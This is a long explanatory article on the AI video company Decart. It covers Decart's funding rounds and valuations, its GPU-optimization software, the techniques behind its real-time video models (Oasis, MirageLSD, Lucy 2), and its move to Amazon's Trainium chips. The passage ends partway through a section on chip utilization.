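# Decart's $300 million funding round of May 2026 and the sale to Amazon that followed

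## 2023 to August 2025: the company, its business and its first $150 million

Decart is an Israeli-American AI company that develops video models that respond to a user live, and software that makes AI models run faster on the chips they use. On 18 May 2026 it announced $300 million in new funding led by the venture firm Radical Ventures, bringing its total funding above $450 million, according to The Next Web's *Decart raises $300M*. Six months later Amazon agreed to buy the optimization software and hire the founders for about $7.5 billion, as Dina reported in *Amazon buys Decart’s AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn* (2026).

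The software came first, and the company lived on it for most of its first two years.

### Why faster software is worth money

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with the user's input. In training, a computer runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve the output. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so both run on AI chips, which are processors built for that arithmetic. Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) are the most common, and they compete with Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Decart ran everything on Nvidia GPUs until 2025, according to Calcalist's *A two-year-old Israeli unicorn is quietly stress-testing Amazon’s AI future*.

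Training is a huge one-time expense for each model. When it announced its seed round, Decart (2024) cited a Stanford estimate of $191.4 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra. Inference costs money every time the model is used, because the chips must do new calculations for each answer or second of video. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, describes training spending as lumpy and concentrated in a handful of labs, while inference spending rises with usage and never stops.

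About two months after Decart's first public demo, its chief executive, Dean Leitersdorf, said in Ynetnews' *We could have built a great company to sell to Nvidia* that AI video typically cost $100 per hour to generate and that Decart could do it for 25 cents. Giving a million people one free hour each would cost a company $100 million at the typical price and $250,000 at Decart's.

Decart's video products are known as world models, which predict how a scene will look next from what has happened and what a user or machine does. Decart released the first, Oasis, in October 2024 as a free imitation of the game Minecraft. Leitersdorf explained how it works in *Decart’s Dean Leitersdorf on AI-Generated Video Games and Worlds*, a podcast interview with Decart's investor Sequoia Capital. Oasis produces each frame from the player's keystrokes and the past frames, whereas a text-to-video model such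 as OpenAI's Sora produces a clip from a sentence.

People use the term loosely, though. When the interviewer asked whether Oasis was a world model or just a representation in pixels, Leitersdorf answered that it was purely pixels. A game engine keeps a record of each object, so a house looks the same when the player comes back two hours later. A model that works only in pixels lacks that consistency, but it lets a user change anything in the picture by asking. Leitersdorf expected the two approaches to merge within a few years, with one model tracking the state of the game and another drawing it. Decart's press releases nevertheless call Oasis a world model.

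### The founders and their first customers

Leitersdorf received his doctorate at 23 from the Technion, Israel's oldest technical university. He researched distributed computing, which splits one large calculation across many machines, and the Technion credits him with the fastest distributed algorithms for one kind of matrix multiplication for several years in a row. Decart went on to sell something close to this work. Moshe Shalev, the chief product officer, grew up in an ultra-Orthodox household in Bnei Brak, worked in a butcher shop while studying accounting in the evenings, and enlisted at 23, according to Calcalist's *Inside Decart* (2025). He then spent 13 years in Unit 8200, the Israeli army's technical intelligence unit, where he met Leitersdorf in 2021. Shalev went to him with a professional question, and the two talked in a hallway for four hours.

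The third founder is Leitersdorf's younger brother Orian, the chief scientist, who finished his Technion doctorate at an even younger age. Decart's 2024 release and Calcalist's 2025 profile list only two founders, and an early Ynetnews account described Orian only as a doctoral student with a bright future. By August 2026, Globes' *Anthropic acquisition to make Decart founders billionaires* (2026) counted him among three founders who together still owned 64% of the company. It is unclear when he took the title.

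The founders registered Decart on 7 September 2023, and the investor Oren Zeev put in the first money that month, according to The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders*. A month later the army called up Leitersdorf and Shalev for reserve duty that lasted months. They had already begun recruiting researchers while Leitersdorf was doing postdoctoral work in Singapore, which may explain how the company still had a product that winter. By December 2023 it had a multimillion-dollar customer for software that made Nvidia chips work more efficiently.

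Such a product can exist because GPU clusters waste much of their capacity, partly through downtime. Leitersdorf told Sequoia that a training run on a rented cluster would typically crash every few hours, sometimes because of dust on a cable between two machines, which the error message did not mention. His team kept a document of about 200 pages on what could go wrong. General-purpose code also wastes capacity by leaving chips idle between steps. Decart's engineers wrote their own kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation of a model on a chip. By Leitersdorf's account, they also rewrote about half of the memory clean-up in PyTorch, the standard toolkit for building models.

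The ordinary processors in one cluster were only about 3% busy, so the team also used them to generate artificial training data while the GPUs trained. Training soon failed with a missing-file error. Leitersdorf recalled that the extra network traffic had caused the data-loading program to move one of its files to local disk, which left the machines out of sync.

He said Oasis trained in 20 hours and that the best labs would have needed around two weeks, about 17 times as long. This is the seller's own figure, and without the number and type of chips on each side, it is hard to say how much of the difference came from software. Decart also claimed a tenfold gain in efficiency for its customers.

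Even a much smaller gain would justify the price of a licence. A cloud company that has spent $100 million on GPUs and gets 20% more work out of them gains capacity that would otherwise have cost $20 million, while a licence costs a few million. Decart sold licences on this basis without publicity. Calcalist's *From stealth to $3.1 billion in less than a year* described multimillion-dollar deals with major cloud providers. The customers, which Decart has not named, also included AI labs.

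Sources disagree on how much the licences brought in. In October 2024 the company claimed millions of dollars in revenue and an early profit. By August 2025, according to Calcalist's *Decart hits $3.1 billion valuation on $100 million raise*, Leitersdorf was saying that GPU acceleration generated "tens of millions of dollars". Contrary Research estimated that Decart's revenue at that point was between $1 million and $10 million.

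Another of Decart's claims allows a rough check of Contrary's range. Globes' *Israeli AI co Decart raises $100m at $3.1b valuation* reports that Decart said it had used less than $10 million of its investors' money and had paid for GPUs, which cost tens of millions, out of revenue. If the GPUs cost at least $20 million and investors covered at most $10 million of that, customers had paid Decart at least $10 million since its founding, even before counting salaries. That rules out the lower part of Contrary's range unless suppliers gave Decart free computing time. It is compatible with the top of the range if the estimate is for a single year. But the check relies on Decart's own account of its spending, so it can test whether the company's claims are consistent but cannot confirm them.

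### The aim: a trillion dollars, no quick sale

The founders did not want to be an optimization company. "Everyone told us to keep going in that direction," Shalev told Calcalist about the software, adding that the money coming in made it tempting, but it was not the big thing they were after. In December 2024, according to Contrary Research, Leitersdorf said he wanted to build a "kilocorn", a company worth a trillion dollars, rather than pursue a quick acquisition. Around the same time, he told Ynetnews that he and Shalev could have built a great company to sell to Nvidia but were instead building an app for a billion users.

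In the Sequoia interview, Leitersdorf said the founders had seen three openings for a giant company: a chip maker to rival Nvidia, a new cloud provider, or a new kind of consumer experience. The cloud looked very hard because the big incumbents win by default when everyone else fails. A chip maker was a strong second choice. They picked consumer experiences because they thought these could produce a trillion-dollar company in five years rather than thirty. The optimization software was then meant to bring in revenue and make live video cheap enough to offer to the public.

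Leitersdorf told Ynetnews that if the plan failed, the team would move on in five years to "the next craziest thing". In 2026, Amazon agreed to buy the technology of the business he had been reluctant to settle for.

### Three rounds in a year

Venture investors buy new shares in successive rounds, usually called seed, Series A, Series B and so on. Decart closed three rounds in about a year.

| Announced | Round | Amount | Reported valuation | Lead investors |
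|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Seed | $21 million | $100 million | Sequoia Capital |
| December 2024 | Series A | $32 million | About $500 million | Benchmark |
| August 2025 | Series B | $100 million | $3.1 billion | Sequoia Capital, Benchmark, Zeev Ventures |

The amounts raised are better documented than the valuations. Decart announced the first two sums but did not disclose the Series A valuation, and the $500 million figure is an estimate that Calcalist and others published. Garfinkle (2025) reported in *Decart raises $100 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* that the company would not comment on specific numbers for the August 2025 round. Garfinkle named the investors but did not identify a lead, while Contrary Research credits the three returning firms with leading the round jointly.

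The three rounds add up to $153 million, the total Decart gave in August 2025. Four months later, Calcalist reported $156 million, also "across three rounds". The most likely explanation for the difference is a $3 million investment that Contrary Research dates to December 2023, before the seed round. This may be the same money that, according to The Information, Zeev provided in September 2023.

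A pre-money valuation is the agreed value of a company before a new investment, and a post-money valuation includes the new money. The investors' share is the amount they put in divided by the post-money valuation. If the $500 million valuation for Decart's Series A was post-money, $32 million bought 32/500, or 6.4%, of the company. If it was pre-money, the company was worth $532 million after the investment and the $32 million bought 6.0%. InvestGame, which tracks deals in the games industry, gives a post-money valuation of just over $500 million, so 6.4% is about right.

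The same calculation gives the seed investors 21%, since Calcalist's *Decart raises $25 million, surges to $500 million valuation* described the $100 million valuation as post-money. It gives the August 2025 investors 3.2%. Someone who owned all of Decart before the seed round would have kept about 72% after the three rounds, ignoring any shares set aside for staff, so the founders gave up little control to raise $153 million.

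The August 2025 round also shows that a headline valuation can rest on little evidence. A few funds paid $100 million for about a thirtieth of the company, and the $3.1 billion figure assumes that the remaining shares were worth the same price.

### What the investors saw, and who doubted it

In *Partnering with Decart*, Sequoia Capital made an argument about cost by comparing the company to Google. The firm argued that Google had won in search partly because it ran on cheap consumer hardware while its rivals bought expensive servers. Shaun Maguire, who led the seed round, estimated in the podcast that Google needed about five times as much computing power because cheap machines failed so often, but that each unit cost a fiftieth as much, which left a tenfold advantage. Maguire thought Decart would have a similar edge over any company that only built applications, because it optimized every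 layer from the chip to the picture on the screen. He also said Decart had achieved nothing yet and was a very long way from deserving the comparison.

By the Series A, Decart had also found an audience with Oasis, which it said had drawn its first million users in just over three days. Victor Lazarte, the Benchmark partner who commented on the investment, emphasised lower costs and the removal of barriers to entry. SiliconANGLE's *AI world model startup Decart reels in $32M* (2024) listed the efficiency software as the first of the company's two products, so Decart still had one source of income and one popular demo.

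The valuation then rose about sixfold in eight months. The reasons reported in August 2025 came mainly from Decart itself: software revenue in the tens of millions, almost none of the investors' money spent, and a new model called Mirage that restyled live video on command. Decart also claimed a wider cost advantage than before, comparing its 25 cents per hour with $1,400 for Google's Veo 3 Fast, a ratio of 5,600 to 1. This comparison favors Decart because the $1,400 looks like Google's selling price, while the 25 cents is Decart's own cost, and the two models do different work at different quality. By August 2026 Decart was charging one or two cents per second for its live models, or $36 to $72 per hour. The $1,400 price is still about 20 to 40 times as high.

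Most of the money came from firms that already held Decart's shares. Globes said this was rare for such a young start-up, since start-ups usually seek new investors in each round. The existing investors knew the accounts better than any outsider, but they also stood to report a sixfold gain on their earlier stakes, so the $3.1 billion valuation is weaker evidence of Decart's worth than a new investor's bid would have been. The one new fund that Garfinkle named was the Israeli firm Aleph, and Globes guessed that it came in through a partner who had once worked at Benchmark. However, the founders had told Calcalist in the spring that they had turned down offers at billion-dollar valuations. If so, outsiders had been willing to pay at least twice the Series A price before the existing investors went higher.

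Globes also raised the possibility of a sale. Nvidia had recently bought two Israeli companies with somewhat similar technology, Run:ai and Deci, in what the paper called a billion-dollar acquisition. Decart's valuation was about three times that, which suggests its investors were paying for its video plans as well as its software.

Half of the ten funds Decart spoke to for its seed round passed because they could not see what the final product was. One well-known investor, whom the founders call Sarah, told them that Israelis did not know how to train models and that the country had missed generative AI. The founders hung her photograph in the office. In November 2024 Calcalist compared the jump in Decart's valuation to $500 million with the boom of 2021, when valuations soared before companies had meaningful revenue.

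In the podcast, Sonya Huang, Maguire's colleague at Sequoia, asked Leitersdorf why Decart shouldn't concentrate on its product and leave the efficiency problems it was working on to Nvidia and others, which have thousands of very capable people working on them. Decart had only 25 people in November 2024 and a little over 60 the next August. Leitersdorf expected chip makers and cloud providers to fix most of these problems within a year or two, and said that technical advantages do not last. He argued that doing everything in-house would bring Decart to market one or two years before anyone else, and that it would have to use that time to build something harder to copy, such as a brand.

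## October 2024 to the end of 2025: generating video fast enough to respond

The video plans that Decart's investors were funding required a model that could generate video live, which ordinary video generators don't have to do. A model such as Sora works on all the frames of a clip together, so each frame can depend on later frames as well as earlier ones. This helps quality, but viewers can't watch the first frame until the model has finished the last, and they can't change the video partway through. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models*, found that a model of this type took 219 seconds to produce a 128-frame clip. A player who presses a key expects the picture to change almost at once, so a live model has to generate one frame at a time and finish each frame before the next is due.

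### How a model makes the next frame

Google researchers had done this for one game two months before Decart released Oasis. In *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024) presented GameNGen, a model that imitates the 1993 shooter DOOM. They had a program play the real game, recorded the screen and the key presses, and trained the model to predict the next frame. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, puts the recordings at 900 hours.

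Generating a frame starts with compression. A GameNGen frame has 320 by 256 pixels with three color values each, or 245,760 numbers. An encoder turns each 8-by-8-pixel patch into four numbers, which leaves 5,120, one forty-eighth as many. The model does most of its computation on this compressed version.

GameNGen is a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise in repeated steps. To train such a model, engineers mix random noise into a real compressed frame:

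$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

Here $z_0$ is the clean frame, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set how much of each goes into the mixture at step $t$. The network estimates the noise in the mixture, and training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error.

To make a new frame, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step. The model also receives the recent frames and the user's inputs, so the new frame continues the scene and reflects the latest key press. A decoder then turns the compressed frame into pixels. The model adds the new frame to its history and repeats the process for the next one.

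Write $x_n$ for frame $n$ and $a_n$ for the user's action at that point. The probability of a whole video, given everything the user did, is then a product of next-frame predictions:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_N \mid a_1,\dots,a_N)=\prod_{n=1}^{N} p(x_n \mid x_{<n},\, a_{\le n})$$

Each factor is the probability of one frame given the frames before it and the actions so far. The formula assumes that no frame depends on what the user does later, which is true of any game. In practice a model cannot take in the whole history, so GameNGen receives only its last 64 frames and the last 64 actions, a little over three seconds of play.

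### Thirty-three milliseconds

To generate 30 frames per second, a model has about 33 milliseconds for each frame. A hypothetical model that needs 50 denoising steps per frame, at 10 milliseconds each, would take 500 milliseconds and produce only two frames per second.

Most of the time saved comes from taking fewer steps. On a single Google TPU, one GameNGen step took 10 milliseconds, and the encoder and decoder together added another 10 per frame. A frame made in four steps therefore took 50 milliseconds, which gives 20 frames per second. Valevski and colleagues checked quality with a standard measure of how closely a predicted frame matches the real one. Four steps scored 32.6 decibels and 64 steps scored 32.2, so the extra steps did not improve quality, but a single step scored only 25.5. The researchers suspected that four steps were enough because DOOM's images are all alike and the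 previous frames determine most of the next one. Only the second reason applies to a model meant for any kind of scene.

For general video, engineers use distillation, training a fast "student" model to match the results of a slow "teacher". Yin and colleagues used it to build CausVid, cutting the number of steps from 50 to four. The student makes a video, and two networks process a copy with noise added. The teacher estimates how to move the copy towards real video, while the other network, trained on the student's output, estimates how to move it towards what the student usually makes. The difference between the two estimates shows how to adjust the student. CausVid produced its first frames after 1.3 seconds and then ran at 9.4 frames per second on one GPU.

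Four steps would bring the hypothetical model down to 40 milliseconds, still 7 milliseconds over the limit before any decoding, so each step also has to be faster. A smaller network needs less arithmetic. Better kernels reduce the time lost between operations, which matters more in live video than elsewhere because GPUs work best on large batches and a live model handles one frame for one user. Decart had been selling this kind of improvement since 2023.

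Video can play at a high frame rate and still respond late to a user's input. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) argued in *Self Forcing* that a model is real-time only if it also has low latency, meaning a short delay between an input and the output that responds to it. Their model reached 17 frames per second when it generated compressed frames in groups of three, but it took 0.69 seconds to show the first frames. Generating compressed frames one at a time cut that delay to 0.45 seconds but lowered the speed to 8.9 frames per second.

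### Drift

Making video frame by frame creates another problem, known as drift. A model usually learns to predict the next frame from real recordings, where the past frames are flawless. When it runs live, it predicts from its own output, which contains small errors of a kind absent from its training data. These errors make the next frame slightly worse, and they accumulate as the video continues.

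Valevski and colleagues trained a version of GameNGen without any countermeasure against image degradation and had the player stand still, so the picture should hardly have changed. It degraded badly after 20 to 30 frames, or at most a second and a half.

Language models also build on their own output but suffer less from accumulated errors. The researcher primecai points out in the blog post *On error accumulation in causal AR world models* that everything a language model produces is still a valid token from a fixed vocabulary. Pixels have no such vocabulary, so errors can grow into blur, garish color and broken shapes.

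One remedy, used for GameNGen, is to add a random amount of noise to the past frames during training and tell the network how much was added. The network learned to correct errors in those frames instead of copying them, and the video no longer broke down in the standing-still test. Ten people who compared short generated clips with clips of the real game picked the real one 58 to 60% of the time. After five to ten minutes of generated play, they were right only half the time, no better than guessing. The researchers, who knew the model's weaknesses, could often tell the difference within seconds.

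In *Diffusion Forcing*, Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues (2024) took the idea further by giving each frame in a training video its own random noise level. Noise hides part of a frame, so the model learns to reconstruct frames from neighbors that are clear, partly hidden or almost gone. During generation, the researchers labeled finished frames as slightly noisy so that the model would rely less on their details. On Minecraft footage, their model stayed stable for about 1,000 frames, while one trained only on clean history quickly broke down. They supported this with sample videos from a small network, which are weaker evidence than a score. Decart used the technique in both Oasis and its next model.

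Self forcing, which Huang and colleagues published in June 2025, addresses the cause of the mismatch. During training, the model generates a whole video from its own earlier frames, as it will in use, and the training procedure evaluates the complete video. The researchers compared self forcing with the older methods on VBench, a benchmark for generated video. All the models below take four steps per frame and use the same kind of distillation.

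| Past frames used in training | VBench score, three compressed frames at a time | VBench score, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Real and clean | 82.32 | 78.12 |
| Real with added noise | 82.76 | 80.56 |
| The model's own output | 84.31 | 84.26 |

The right-hand column matters most for live video. Generating one frame at a time shortens the response time, but it also adds rounds in which errors can build up. As a result, the older methods lost between two and four points, while self forcing lost almost nothing. The extra training took about an hour and a half on 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

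Huang and colleagues still saw quality fall in videos much longer than those used in training. In November 2026, *Trajectory Forcing* noted that color shifts and blur appear even with models trained on their own output, so the mismatch cannot be the only cause. *Rolling Forcing* reduces drift by denoising several frames together, with more noise on the later ones. Huang and colleagues had objected to earlier methods of this type because they partly generate future frames before the user has acted. With *Rolling Forcing*, too, the next few frames cannot fully respond to a new command.

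### Oasis, October 2024

Decart released Oasis on 31 October 2024 with Etched, a start-up that was designing a chip called Sohu to run only transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Decart and Etched's *Oasis* (2024) explains that they built both the encoder and the denoising network as transformers partly so that the model would run fast on Sohu. GameNGen had used an older type of network. Oasis's denoising network alternates between layers that relate the parts of a frame to each other and layers that relate the frame to earlier ones.

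To counter drift, Decart and Etched trained Oasis with diffusion forcing and added a method they called dynamic noising. In the first denoising steps of each new frame, the system adds noise to the past frames, which hides their flaws while the broad layout takes shape. It then gradually removes that noise so that fine detail can carry over. Huang and colleagues later listed Oasis among the systems that add noise to past frames while running. They argued that this makes successive frames less consistent, adds delay, and does not fix the underlying mismatch.

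The public demo ran on H100 GPUs at 20 frames per second in 360p, well below the resolution of ordinary online video. Decart reported 47 milliseconds per frame, which fits that rate. It said most public software for speeding up language models did not suit Oasis, so it used software it had been developing for its customers, including code for splitting one user's frame across several GPUs. Decart claimed to generate an hour of video for 25 cents but did not say how many GPUs each player needed, which directly affects that cost.

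Decart and Etched's claim that Oasis had to be "over 100x faster" than other video models to be interactive is inconsistent with their own figures. They wrote that other models took 10 to 20 seconds to make one second of video, so a model 10 to 20 times faster would keep pace with playback. The larger number seems to come from comparing the time for a whole second of video with the time for a single frame. The other models also made larger and more varied pictures.

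It is unclear what footage Decart used for training. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered Minecraft runs without a game engine* reported that Oasis drew on an open OpenAI dataset of 70,000 hours of Minecraft video. Most online recordings do not include the player's key presses, so OpenAI had used a separate model to infer them from the picture. PC Gamer's *AI-generated Minecraft unveiled, showcasing AI's unlimited ability to copy things but worse* repeated a figure of millions of hours. Both could be true only if Decart added a great deal of other footage. *No Game Engine Required*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the training data as undisclosed. Even the smaller figure is almost 80 times what GameNGen used.

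Players could move around, break and place blocks, open chests and fight to keep their health, all without a game program. The demo was free and ran in a web browser, so the million users Decart counted in the demo's first days show curiosity more than lasting demand. Outside engineers could download a version with 500 million parameters, but the online demo used a larger one.

Above all, players noticed how quickly the world in Oasis became inconsistent. Willison wrote in *Genie 2* that whenever he looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, the model replaced his surroundings with a new place. This happens because the model's only record of the world is a limited run of recent frames. Once all of those frames show blank sky, they contain nothing about any house that stood there. The ammunition count in GameNGen lasts longer than three seconds only because it is always on the screen.

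Decart and Etched listed limited memory among the model's faults, along with blurry distant scenery and poor control of the player's inventory. They expected a larger model and more data to fix most of these faults, but the GameNGen results give some reason to doubt that this would fix memory. When Valevski and colleagues doubled the history from 32 to 64 frames, the score rose only from 22.31 to 22.36 decibels, and they concluded that longer memory would probably need a different design or training method. About a month after Oasis, Google DeepMind announced a world model called Genie 2 and said that it could remember parts of a scene that had left view, though the public could not try it.

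Etched said in *Oasis* (2024) that its Sohu chip, which was not yet on sale, would run models with over 100 billion parameters in 4K video. Decart said that Sohu would serve ten times as many users as an H100 for the same price and power. Siddharth Garg, a professor at New York University, was "very skeptical" that a more specialized design alone could produce a tenfold gain, according to NYU's *This AI-generated version of Minecraft may represent the future of real-time video*. Decart tuned its next model for Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100.

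### MirageLSD, mid-2025

MirageLSD, which Decart released in mid-2025 after about half a year of work, changes the look of a live video. A user points a camera at a room or streams a game, types a description, and sees the same scene in the new style. In Decart's notation, the model predicts each new frame $F_{i+1}$ from its last few output frames $(F_{i-2}, F_{i-1}, F_i)$, the latest input frame $I_{i+1}$ and the text prompt $P$.

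Oasis had to invent whatever came into view. MirageLSD's task is easier in this respect because the camera gives it a fresh picture of the real scene many times a second. If the user turns away from a table and back again, the table is still in the input, but the model may draw it differently the second time. Decart said a longer memory would help keep characters and scenery consistent. It also said that extreme style changes could distort objects and that users had little control over individual parts of the picture.

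Drift remained a danger because the model's output still feeds back into it. Decart again used diffusion forcing, then trained the model further on deliberately damaged past frames. The damage imitated the kind of flaws the model itself produces, which are more specific than random noise. While the model runs, an extra signal marks the past frames as unreliable.

Decart called MirageLSD the first model to generate video "infinitely" and said that video from earlier models broke down after 20 to 30 seconds. GameNGen had already run for many minutes, so the claim can be true only of models that handle any kind of scene. Decart gave no scores for video quality over time, so the main evidence for the claim is its demonstrations.

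Decart used all three of the remedies described above to make the model faster. It distilled the model to take fewer steps, and it removed parameters and resized the rest of the network to suit the GPU. It also wrote very large kernels that do the work of many small ones and exchange data between GPUs while they calculate. Decart said these changes together cut the time per frame to below 40 milliseconds, slightly less than the 41.7 milliseconds allowed at 24 frames per second. The Decoder's *Decart launches MirageLSD, an AI model that transforms live video feeds* gave a lower rate of 20 frames per second, at 768 by 432 pixels.

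Decart advertised this as "zero latency" and as a 16-fold improvement in response time over earlier models. The factor probably comes from a comparison with CausVid, which Decart cites. CausVid took 0.69 seconds in tests by Huang and colleagues, about 17 times Decart's 40 milliseconds. Their own frame-by-frame model took 0.45 seconds, which would reduce the improvement to about 11-fold. Those tests used a single H100, while Decart's kernels pass data between several GPUs, so some of the gain may come from using more hardware. A user also waits for the video to travel to Decart's servers and back. On its product page, *Mirage LSD*, Decart promises responses in under 100 milliseconds, a limit more than twice the time per frame but still fast enough for many live uses.

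The same page compares MirageLSD's 0.04 seconds with 64 seconds for Google's Veo 3, a ratio of 1,600. Veo 3 was making an eight-second clip, so it needed about eight seconds of computing for each second of video. The 64-second wait matters to someone who wants to steer the picture, but the factor of eight is a better guide to the cost of generating video. Even that ignores differences in hardware and picture quality. By November 2026, other groups had made video generation run in real time using few-step methods. *Causal Self Forcing* (2026) lists seven of these, including CausVid and Self Forcing.

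### Oasis 2.0, September 2025

Oasis 2.0 works differently from the first model, despite its name. In the guide *Mirage Minecraft Mod*, Decart employee Snir (2025) describes it as an add-on that runs real Minecraft footage through MirageLSD. The earliest version listed by Mado Hosting, which rents out game servers, dates from 3 September 2025.

Minecraft first draws its three-dimensional world as usual. The add-on copies that picture before the game adds the menus and the row of items at the bottom, and sends it to Decart's servers. When the restyled picture comes back, the add-on displays it, and Minecraft draws the menus on top. A player can type a prompt and walk through the same world restyled to look like Venice or the Wild West, while the game's rules stay the same.

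This avoids the worst fault of the first Oasis, because Minecraft itself keeps track of every block. The design is close to the merger of approaches that Leitersdorf had predicted to Sequoia, except that Minecraft's ordinary code, rather than a second model, tracks the blocks. Oasis 2.0 is therefore not evidence that Decart had solved the memory problem in a generated world.

Decart claimed 1080p at 30 frames per second, according to Sportskeeda's *Decart announces improved Minecraft generative AI game, but it's far from playable*. A 1080p picture has 6.25 times as many pixels as the 768 by 432 that The Decoder reported for MirageLSD. At 30 frames per second instead of 24, the model would have to produce almost eight times as many pixels per second as it did a few months earlier. A simpler explanation is that Decart's figure may refer to the player's screen, which can have a higher resolution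 than the model works at because the add-on rescales each frame before sending it and again before displaying it.

Decart's *Oasis 2.0* also gives a streaming rate of 30 frames per second, but the add-on's download page on CurseForge carried a warning that the frame rate might drop and that the resolution "isn't perfect". Sportskeeda's reviewer found the add-on much better than the first Oasis but still not playable, because the restyled blocks blended into their surroundings. Decart later replaced MirageLSD in the add-on with Lucy Restyle Live, one of the family of video-editing models that became the company's main video product.

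## 2025 to May 2026: moving onto Amazon's Trainium chips

Decart began to move away from running only on Nvidia GPUs in the summer of 2025. According to Calcalist, an Amazon representative approached Dean Leitersdorf at a conference that summer, and Decart agreed to test Trainium. Annapurna Labs, a chip designer that Amazon had bought a decade earlier for $350 million, develops Trainium. Amazon rents the chips out through its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

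The results were better than expected, and Amazon invited Leitersdorf to appear that December at re:Invent, its cloud conference. He had 26 days' notice, and the team started preparing 12 days before the show. Amazon rejected anything that worked "only 99.9% of the time", so the demo had 16 backup systems and plans in case an entire Amazon server farm failed. Leitersdorf spent five minutes on stage changing his appearance on screen while Trainium3 chips generated the video live.

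His brother Orian gave a more technical talk the same week, in which he turned his own image into a lizard on video. The picture was choppy, which he blamed on the Wi-Fi. Kazuya published a machine transcript of the talk in *Break through AI performance and cost barriers with AWS Trainium*. The transcript is the fullest public account of why Decart thought the chip suited its models.

### How Trainium differs from a GPU

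A GPU spreads a calculation over many small processors. An Nvidia H100 has more than a hundred of them, called streaming multiprocessors, each with a small, fast memory. *PackInfer* (2026) describes how a GPU kernel divides the work into blocks and each multiprocessor copies the data for its block from the chip's large main memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Trainium3 has only eight cores, each much larger than a multiprocessor on an H100. According to AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI*, each core contains a tensor engine, which multiplies matrices on a grid of 128 by 128 arithmetic units. A vector engine handles operations that combine several inputs, such as averages, a scalar engine handles operations on one number at a time, and a fourth engine runs general-purpose code. The four engines in a core can work at the same time and share 32 MiB of fast on-chip memory, compared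 with well under 1 MiB for an H100 multiprocessor.

Suppose a video model represents a frame as 4,096 patches with 4,096 numbers each, stored in BF16, a format that uses two bytes per number. The frame would take up 32 MiB, which is all the on-chip memory of one core, or an eighth of the chip's total.

*Hardware Accelerators for Generative AI* explains that software on Trainium has to decide what to keep in that memory and when to replace it, whereas an ordinary processor's cache does this automatically. *NeuronMLP* (2025) notes that poor decisions cause extra data transfers to and from HBM and leave the tensor engine waiting.

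The programming tools differ too. Nvidia's platform, CUDA, has a huge base of existing code, and industry observers told Calcalist that Amazon still trailed because of it. Engineers can write a model for Trainium in PyTorch and let Amazon's compiler translate it, or write kernels in Amazon's own language, NKI, which gives them direct control over each engine and data transfer. Joe Rowell of the AI company Poolside, who spoke in the same session as Orian Leitersdorf, said Poolside normally used NKI for the last 10% of performance. He also advised anyone moving to Trainium to ask AWS for help.

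For image and video models, the difference can be far more than 10%. In *DIFFLET*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) moved five open models to Trainium2, the previous generation. They ran each model with PyTorch's standard code for attention, the operation that relates every part of a picture to every other part, and then with kernels written for the chip. These kernels made each denoising step 1.2 to 4.3 times faster on four of the models. The standard code for the fifth, Wan 2.1, would not compile for an 81-frame video because it needed almost 8 million instructions and the compiler's limit was 5 million.

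### Fitting a model to the chip

New kernels don't change the model itself, but Decart also designed its next model, Lucy 2, around the hardware. *Introducing Lucy 2* describes how the company ran small timing tests on the chip, used them to predict how many clock cycles each operation would take, and chose the model's architecture based on those predictions.

A model tuned for one chip can run badly on another, even when both have plenty of computing power, because its layers may be the wrong width for the second chip. Trainium3's tensor engine, for example, combines up to 128 pairs of numbers at a time for each result in BF16, and up to 512 in its 8-bit mode. A layer 640 numbers wide fills exactly five passes in BF16. In 8-bit mode it fills one pass and a quarter of the next, wasting 37.5% of the engine's capacity across the two. A layer 512 or 1,024 numbers wide would waste none. Engineers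 designing a model for Trainium can choose one of those widths before training, but those who receive a finished model usually cannot change its width without retraining it.

Decart also tried to keep each layer's results in on-chip memory until the next layer needed them. Orian Leitersdorf said that trips to HBM had been one of the biggest obstacles to low latency, and that with Trainium's larger memories Decart could avoid them "for the entire model". This can apply only to the intermediate results, because the chip's eight on-chip memories hold 256 MiB in total, enough for about 270 million 8-bit parameters, and most video models have billions. The parameters must still come from HBM.

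Starting a kernel also takes time. *Runway Characters* (2026) describes a 57-billion-parameter model that animates talking faces live. It makes four denoising passes through 60 blocks for each compressed frame, or 240 attention calls. If each call took 10 microseconds to start, the delays would total 2.4 milliseconds, about a quarter of the 10 milliseconds per frame that Decart reported on Trainium. Decart avoids most of these starts with "mega-kernels", like the very large kernels it wrote for MirageLSD. Dean Leitersdorf said at re:Invent that one mega-kernel ran a language model, a video model and the encoder connecting them on one chip at the same time.

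The cores running a large model also have to exchange data. Trainium has separate units for this, so the engines can keep calculating during the exchange. Decart's engineers checked for idle time with Amazon's profiler, which shows what each engine is doing at every moment.

Decart released Lucy 2 in January 2026. It edits live video from text prompts and reference images, so a streamer can become another character or a shopper can try on a jacket. Decart says it outputs 1080p video at 30 frames per second. To limit drift, Decart used a training method close to self forcing. The company says streams can run for hours without degrading, but it published demonstrations of this rather than scores. The launch post doesn't name the chip, referring only to "the accelerator", but in May 2026 Decart confirmed that Lucy 2 was running on Trainium3.

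### What 80% utilization means

Engineers measure how well a model uses a chip by its Model FLOPS Utilization (MFU). FLOPS are floating-point operations per second, the basic unit of arithmetic speed. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) gives the formula for language models in terms of tokens per second. The equivalent for video is:

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{operations needed per frame} \times \text{frames per second}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak operations per second per chip}}$$

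The top line counts only the calculations the model requires. For inference, *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) counts two operations per active parameter for each token, plus the operations needed for attention. In a video model, the tokens are patches of the picture.

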